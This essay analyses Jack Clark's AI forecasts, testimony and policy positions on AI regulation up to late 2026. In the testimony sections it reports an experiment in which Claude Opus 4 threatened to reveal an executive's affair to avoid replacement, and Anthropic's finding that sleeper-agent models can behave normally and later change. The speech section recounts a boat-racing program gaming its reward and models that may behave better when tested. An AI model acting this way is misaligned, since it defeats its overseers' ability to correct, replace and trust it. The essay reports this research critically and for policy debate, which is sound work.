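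Clark writes that if the event has not happened by the end of 2028, this will reveal "some fundamental deficiency" in current methods. Taken literally, that implies a 40% chance that current methods have such a deficiency. But the event could also come a year late because chips were scarce or one step was harder than expected. Clark himself concluded from GPT-2 that people who understand a technology are bad at predicting when things will happen.

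The essay also contains a small calculation about alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Suppose an alignment technique is 99.9% accurate and each model trains the next. Clark writes that accuracy falls to 95.12% after 50 generations and 60.5% after 500. The first figure is right, since 0.999 to the 50th power is 0.9512. The second should be 60.6%. (60.5% is what a technique with 99% accuracy would give after only 50 generations.)

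The slip matters much less than the assumptions that the error is the same size in every generation and that no human or machine ever corrects it. If developers tested each model and fixed the problems they found, the losses would not necessarily accumulate. If smarter models are harder to align, though, the decline would be faster than in Clark's figures. He also does not say what it would mean for a technique to be 99.9% accurate. The example shows that small errors can compound, but it does not estimate how fast they would.

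### Engineering and research

The forecast is weakest in its step from engineering to research. Clark thought AI could perhaps already automate all of AI engineering, but said it was not clear how much of the research it could do, which was also why he gave 2027 only a 30% chance. He thought the field needed some creativity and unorthodox insight, and that AI had not yet shown these "in a transformative and major way". In his best example, mathematicians tried a Gemini model on about 700 problems from the collection left by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, only one of which they considered interesting.

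This description was out of date by December 2026. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says the company took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute is about who had the idea, so it bears on creativity.

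Other results leave less room for such doubts. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, which had been an open problem for decades. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). In December Anthropic posted a counterexample that one of its internal models had found. It settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras described it in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

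AI can evidently produce original ideas in mathematics. Clark conceded in May that mathematics and computer science might be unusually well suited to AI. There is some truth to this, because a proof checker can quickly show whether an argument works, whereas a new way of training models may take weeks of expensive computing to test and may work on small models but not on large ones. In one of Clark's own examples, Anthropic's AI agents beat a human-designed method on a safety research problem, but only on a small scale, and their techniques did not carry over to a production model.

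Epoch AI found something similar when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for its own employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). These are failures more of judgement than of invention, and a model would also need judgement to train its successor unaided.

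Forecasters disagreed in autumn 2026 about how soon AI could do the work of AI researchers. The AI Futures Project wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained that he had moved from expecting superintelligence in a decade or so to expecting AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI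 better than any human expert before 2029. Clark's forecast requires less than this, so the two probabilities are not directly comparable. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

The laboratories' own reports are no more consistent. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

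Amdahl's law makes DeepMind's October finding less surprising. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes coding ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half still takes as long. In the essay, Clark applies this law to the wider economy, where he expects slow steps such as drug trials to limit the speed-up, but not to the laboratories, where he says AI is "massively speeding up" the people who build it. His forecast could still be right without a speed-up, since a model could train its successor slowly. The 88% is more of a problem for the forecast, because he was predicting research with no humans involved.

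It is unclear whether Clark has changed his figures since May. By his own reasoning, he should probably raise the one for 2027, because he kept it low mainly for AI's lack of creativity, and AI has now shown creativity in at least one field. He would then have to raise the cumulative figure for 2028 too. If he raised the 2027 figure to 45%, say, and left the 2028 figure at 60%, the chance of success in 2028 after a failure in 2027 would drop from 43% to 27%. He would have become more pessimistic about that year after seeing better evidence about AI. To keep the chance at 43%, he would have to raise the 2028 figure to about 69%.

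## Testimony, public warnings and disputes over regulation

In April 2018, three years before his paper with Whittlestone, Clark argued for government monitoring of AI in testimony to a House oversight subcommittee (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2018). He listed things nobody could measure. For example, makers of self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret, and robotics researchers had no standard tests. He suggested making NIST the government's main agency for measuring AI, and perhaps reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced more than 700 reports between 1972 and 1995. He wrote that, however well-meaning the witnesses were, the government would get the most accurate view of AI by studying it for itself.

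He also asked for more funded doctoral places, retraining for workers, and talks between officials and researchers about ethical norms. He thought lawmakers could later use the norms as templates for legislation.

### From deepfakes to the Security Council

Clark testified twice in June 2019. One hearing, before the House Intelligence Committee, was about deepfakes, realistic fake media made with AI. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), he warned that the problem would get worse and that people would have to distrust digital media by default. He proposed research on detectors, labels on social media showing where a picture came from, and editing software that keeps a log of changes. He also thought some of the best defences had little to do with AI. Making it harder for criminals to fake a phone number, for instance, could help stop telephone fraud with synthetic voices. He suspected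 that large-scale regulation would be needed eventually, but wanted the government to begin by measuring how good the fakes and the detectors were.

Two weeks later, in written testimony to the House Science Committee (2019), he called for a publicly funded "weather forecasting service" for AI. He wanted NIST to develop tests for bias, and federal agencies to be more open about the AI systems they bought.

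His requests changed little after he moved to Anthropic. In 2022 he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee about infrastructure for testing and experiments. He later told the House Science Committee in a written statement that Anthropic endorsed the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give academics computing power and data through a National AI Research Resource. He wrote the statement soon after the resource's pilot began.

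Clark's tone had changed by May 2023, when he told NPR (2023) that regulators were treating AI like a normal technology that develops slowly and predictably, and that the future would be "a lot weirder than the present". That July he briefed the UN Security Council at its first meeting on AI. He said governments could not leave AI development solely to private companies and needed to be able to test powerful systems themselves.

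By 2023, Clark had not asked Congress for anything that would have stopped a company from releasing a model. This position was easier to defend in 2019, when OpenAI's best language model was GPT-2.

### The China committee, June 2025

On 25 June 2025 Clark appeared before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) argued that America could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning was "necessary but not sufficient" because the technology also had to be safe.

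People could misuse a model that was good at biology to make weapons. A model could also do harm that its developers never intended. Clark's example was an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that an executive was about to replace it with another system and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark stressed that the situation was extreme, that nobody had seen such behaviour in real use, and that models from every major laboratory did similar things in tests.

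Clark wanted Congress to tighten export controls on advanced chips and fund more AI model testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. He also wanted federal agencies to adopt AI faster. Under his proposals, agencies would approve whole families of models instead of each new version, and buy directly from the laboratories. Every federal employee who worked with text, images, audio or video would in effect get an AI assistant.

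In September, in written answers to members' *Questions for the Record* (2025), Clark asked Congress to authorise CAISI permanently. He also opposed a decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China. The H20 has the fast memory that a model needs while answering users, and Clark cited an estimate that it was about 20% better at this work than the H100, which Nvidia could not sell there.

Much of this would help Anthropic commercially. It sells models to the government, and American laboratories might buy the chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China. Clark told the committee that for two and a half years every frontier AI company had been underestimating how much computing power it needed. He therefore had an interest in export controls when he testified, though the security argument for them may still be right.

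### How far behind was DeepSeek?

Clark supported his argument with Anthropic's tests of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and updated in May. He estimated that both versions were about six months behind the American frontier at release. In his September answers, he wrote that the original R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six.

| Test | R1, January 2025 | R1, May 2025 | Claude models |
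|---|---|---|---|
| Median speed-up in training another model | 0.4% | 8.5% | 26.25% (Sonnet 3.6), 200% (Opus 4) |
| Designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, out of 100 | About 17 | About 22 | About 50 (Sonnet 3.7), over 80 (Sonnet 4) |
| Refusals on 24 questions about biological weapons | Not given | 4 | 12 and 13 (Claude 4 models) |

An experienced engineer achieved a 400% speed-up on the first test. R1 improved most at hacking, where its success rate on one hard challenge rose from zero to about 40%.

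Clark cited DeepSeek's low refusal rate, four out of 24 questions, as evidence that it lacked Anthropic's safeguards. But the Claude models answered about half of the same questions and were far more capable on the pathogen test, so their higher refusal rate did not clearly make them safer. Clark himself wrote in September that the R1 models did not create "materially new national security risks".

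Outsiders could not repeat the tests because Anthropic kept them private. Clark said developers can train a model to do well on public tests, and he wanted the government to run private ones of its own. That September, CAISI published an evaluation that also found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance and security, so the general conclusion does not depend only on Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek.

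### "Not sure I feel a lot better"

Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, asked Clark whether he should be worried about the blackmail experiment. Clark said no, because American companies do such research and publish it, increasingly in partnership with CAISI. He added that Americans would not hear about it if a Chinese model behaved like this.

Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave normally for six months and then change. Clark replied that Anthropic's research had shown this was possible. He said such "sleeper agents" were very hard to find and that checking one model would take an Anthropic team about a month. Dunn said he was not sure he felt "a lot better", according to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025).

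Dunn had a point, because publishing a study of blackmail tells people about the problem but does not solve it, and Clark had just said that American models had the problem too. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, wrote in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that the exchange was a central example of what frustrated him about Clark and Anthropic. He agreed that they should press for testing but did not think it gave anyone reason to feel reassured.

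Another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, asked for more than Clark did. He wanted a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control of AI and, if uncontrollable systems seemed close, narrowly focused talks with China about precautions. The testing Clark described was voluntary, and Clark pointed out that Anthropic kept "full autonomy" over whether and when to release a model.

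Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, had the opposite worry, that safety work would slow America down. Clark compared safety work to seat belts and airbags, which had helped the car industry sell more cars, and said he had seen no trade-off so far. His claim is plausible for defects that customers notice, but less so for a month-long search for a sleeper agent that probably isn't there, since the search adds nothing a customer can see.

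### The forecast for late 2026

Clark wrote in his testimony that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". He was more definite when a member questioned him that morning, saying that Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026.

The written version is hard to refute, because something can be possible to build even if nobody has built it. But Anthropic had given the White House a fairly specific definition of powerful AI in March 2025. Such a system would match Nobel laureates in most disciplines, use any software a person can use, work alone for days or weeks, and control physical equipment through digital connections.

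The forecast looks good in mathematics, where the thousands of agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem are about as close to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as anyone could have expected by September 2026. The evidence from tests of ordinary professional work, such as Epoch AI's, is much weaker.

"Most disciplines" is the part of the definition that no model had publicly met by early December 2026. The period Clark named was not over, and laboratories do not release all their best models, so the public may learn late that one has met it. Still, Clark's prediction was much closer than those of people who thought in 2025 that such systems were decades away.

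### The October 2025 speech

Four months after the hearing, Clark gave a much more personal account of his fears at a conference in Berkeley, and he published the speech in Import AI as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI, he said, find "a real and mysterious creature".

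To support the image, Clark said he had watched AI gain new abilities for a decade as developers used more computing power, and he saw no technical obstacle ahead. He argued that developers grow these systems more than they design them. They set up the conditions for training, get something too complex for anyone to have planned, and then test it to find out what it can do. Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's newest model at the time, had shown a jump in "situational awareness", as the model sometimes acted as though it knew it was an AI system.

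Developers also do not reliably get the goals they want. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. The program learned that it could score more by circling in the middle of the course, repeatedly hitting the same targets and setting itself on fire, than by finishing the race. Clark saw no difference between that boat and a language model that learns to pursue an imperfect measure of helpfulness.

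AI was starting to write parts of the tools and training systems for its successors. Clark said this was not yet self-improving AI, but he could not rule out that a future system would want a say in its successor's design.

He had told the House Science Committee about the same boat in 2019, but as one example in a list. He thought then that failures of this kind mattered less in practice than careless choices by people, such as training on unrepresentative data. The comparison with language models is a little too strong, because a language model can usually explain what its user wants, whereas the boat program had no concept of a race. But that ability does not make a model do what the user wants, and developers still have to reward something they can measure.

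The weakest step in Clark's argument is his claim that AI was becoming more self-aware and would "therefore" surely come to think about how it might want to be designed. The conclusion does not follow. In a note added to the published speech, he wrote that his policy ideas do not depend on whether AI is really conscious. A model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave better in tests than in use, which is reason enough to worry even if it is not conscious.

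Clark wanted the public to apply pressure. He said people anxious about jobs should "force us to share economic data", and those worried about children's safety or misaligned systems should demand information about these. Anthropic could publish all this voluntarily, but a legal duty would also bind its competitors and would still apply when the findings were embarrassing.

### The charge of regulatory capture

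David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, responded to the speech on social media. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture means that a company or industry shapes rules to serve its own interests.

Dario Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic wanted a single federal standard and had supported California's SB 53 because Congress had not produced one. The law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. Amodei also argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, which were among its most important customers.

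Clark has a large financial interest in the outcome. His fortune of roughly $23 billion consists mostly of Anthropic shares. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all the founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge does not remove the conflict of interest, since Clark would still have more than $4.5 billion and a higher share price would also give him more to donate.

The exemption answers the accusation about start-ups well, because a law that applies to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but not to small companies is a poor way to keep small companies out. Sacks would have had a stronger case if he had looked at the June testimony, where Clark asked for chip restrictions and easier government purchasing.

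Companies can also influence rules without frightening anyone. Clark described this in *Eschatological AI Policy; Virology weapon test; $50m for distributed training* (2025), an essay on the policy work of people who believe AI could end the world. He pointed out that companies negotiating with a government have all the best information and can assign far more people to the talks. When a new law is coming, he wrote, they fight it, or cooperate while trying to bend it to their advantage.

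### Did Anthropic ask for too little?

Others have criticised Clark and Anthropic for weakening the rules they say are needed. The dispute began with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes.

In July 2024, a month after Clark published his doubts about licences and new agencies, Anthropic asked for major changes to the bill. It wanted to limit the state's power to act before harm occurred and to drop a proposed new regulator. Legislators accepted many of the changes. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not quite endorse it. Newsom vetoed the bill.

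Anthropic argued that detailed rules might require the wrong precautions because nobody yet knew which ones worked. This is a reasonable objection to detailed rules, but a less convincing reason to make the state wait for harm, particularly from a company whose founders warn of disasters that might be irreversible.

Anthropic did endorse SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The disclosure rules are close to the forced transparency Clark described in his speech. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for such companies, and the law gives officials no power to block a dangerous model.

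New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Clark complained publicly that it was too broad and might impose fines of millions of dollars for minor infractions, which he said was a risk to smaller companies. State senator Andrew Gounardes, one of its sponsors, replied that he had written it to exclude small companies. Four months later, Sacks made much the same complaint as Clark, but about the laws Anthropic preferred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a milder version of the RAISE Act in December, closer to California's law, and Anthropic welcomed it.

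Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws at the time of the June hearing. Clark told members that he would prefer a federal framework, but that without one they should keep the option of acting at the state level. He warned that an accident with no law in place would lead to extreme overregulation. The Senate removed the moratorium from its budget bill the following week.

Clark's essay on eschatological policy contains a partial defence of modest requests. He imagined an official who is already dealing with a war, inflation and terrorist plots when a young expert announces that something like a god will arrive in two years. Almost anything the official can achieve will look "wildly unsatisfying" compared with the problem. This is a fair reason to accept a weak bill that can pass, but it does not explain why Clark criticised a stronger bill after it had passed.

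### A brake pedal

In 2026 Clark's proposals became more ambitious. He said in June that the AI industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, and that Anthropic wanted to build one. He explained in The Interview's *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026) that a brake would let the world choose to pause AI research while society absorbed the changes, and still benefit from AI in fields such as medicine.

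In September Anthropic proposed that the leading AI companies find a coordinated way to pause development, because humans might lose control of the technology. Clark told NPR that month that slowing AI was a "collective action problem". A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, so none wants to go first even if all would prefer to slow down.

He repeated the warning in October at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, had compared AI to a Formula 1 car that might leave the track and kill people. Clark thought it was worse, more like "Formula 1 at night without maybe brakes in the cars". He also said his children's toys were more heavily regulated than the superintelligence he worked on, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits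 of AI*.

Ge (2026), in *AI宛如高速夜行、没有刹车的F1赛车*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, writes that Clark also used the toy comparison to suggest that developers could test an AI system once and have several countries recognise the result. Countries often accept one another's safety tests for toys. Doing the same for AI would make regulation cheaper for companies, but they could use a country with lax testers to gain access to all the other markets.

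In 2024 Clark had doubted the wisdom of a worldwide pause, partly because governments seldom give back the powers they receive. "Policy is a ratchet," he wrote, in a passage that Willison quoted. His position in 2026 is not a simple reversal, because he asked for the ability to pause rather than an immediate pause. In 2024 he had also not ruled out significant regulation if models kept improving, as they then did.

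But for a brake to work, someone must decide when to use it and check that every laboratory has stopped. If companies do this among themselves, competition authorities may object, and any company can quit. Clark said in Bangkok that "it cannot only be companies making these decisions". If governments do it, they will need inspectors and the power to punish cheating, much like the apparatus he warned about in 2024. He may now think the danger justifies it, but he has not clearly said so.

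China makes a pause even harder. Clark told Congress in 2025 that America could manage dangerous AI behaviour at home but not in China, and he estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind. If that gap still held, American laboratories could pause on their own for about six months before losing their lead. A longer pause would need China's agreement and a way to check that Chinese laboratories were complying.
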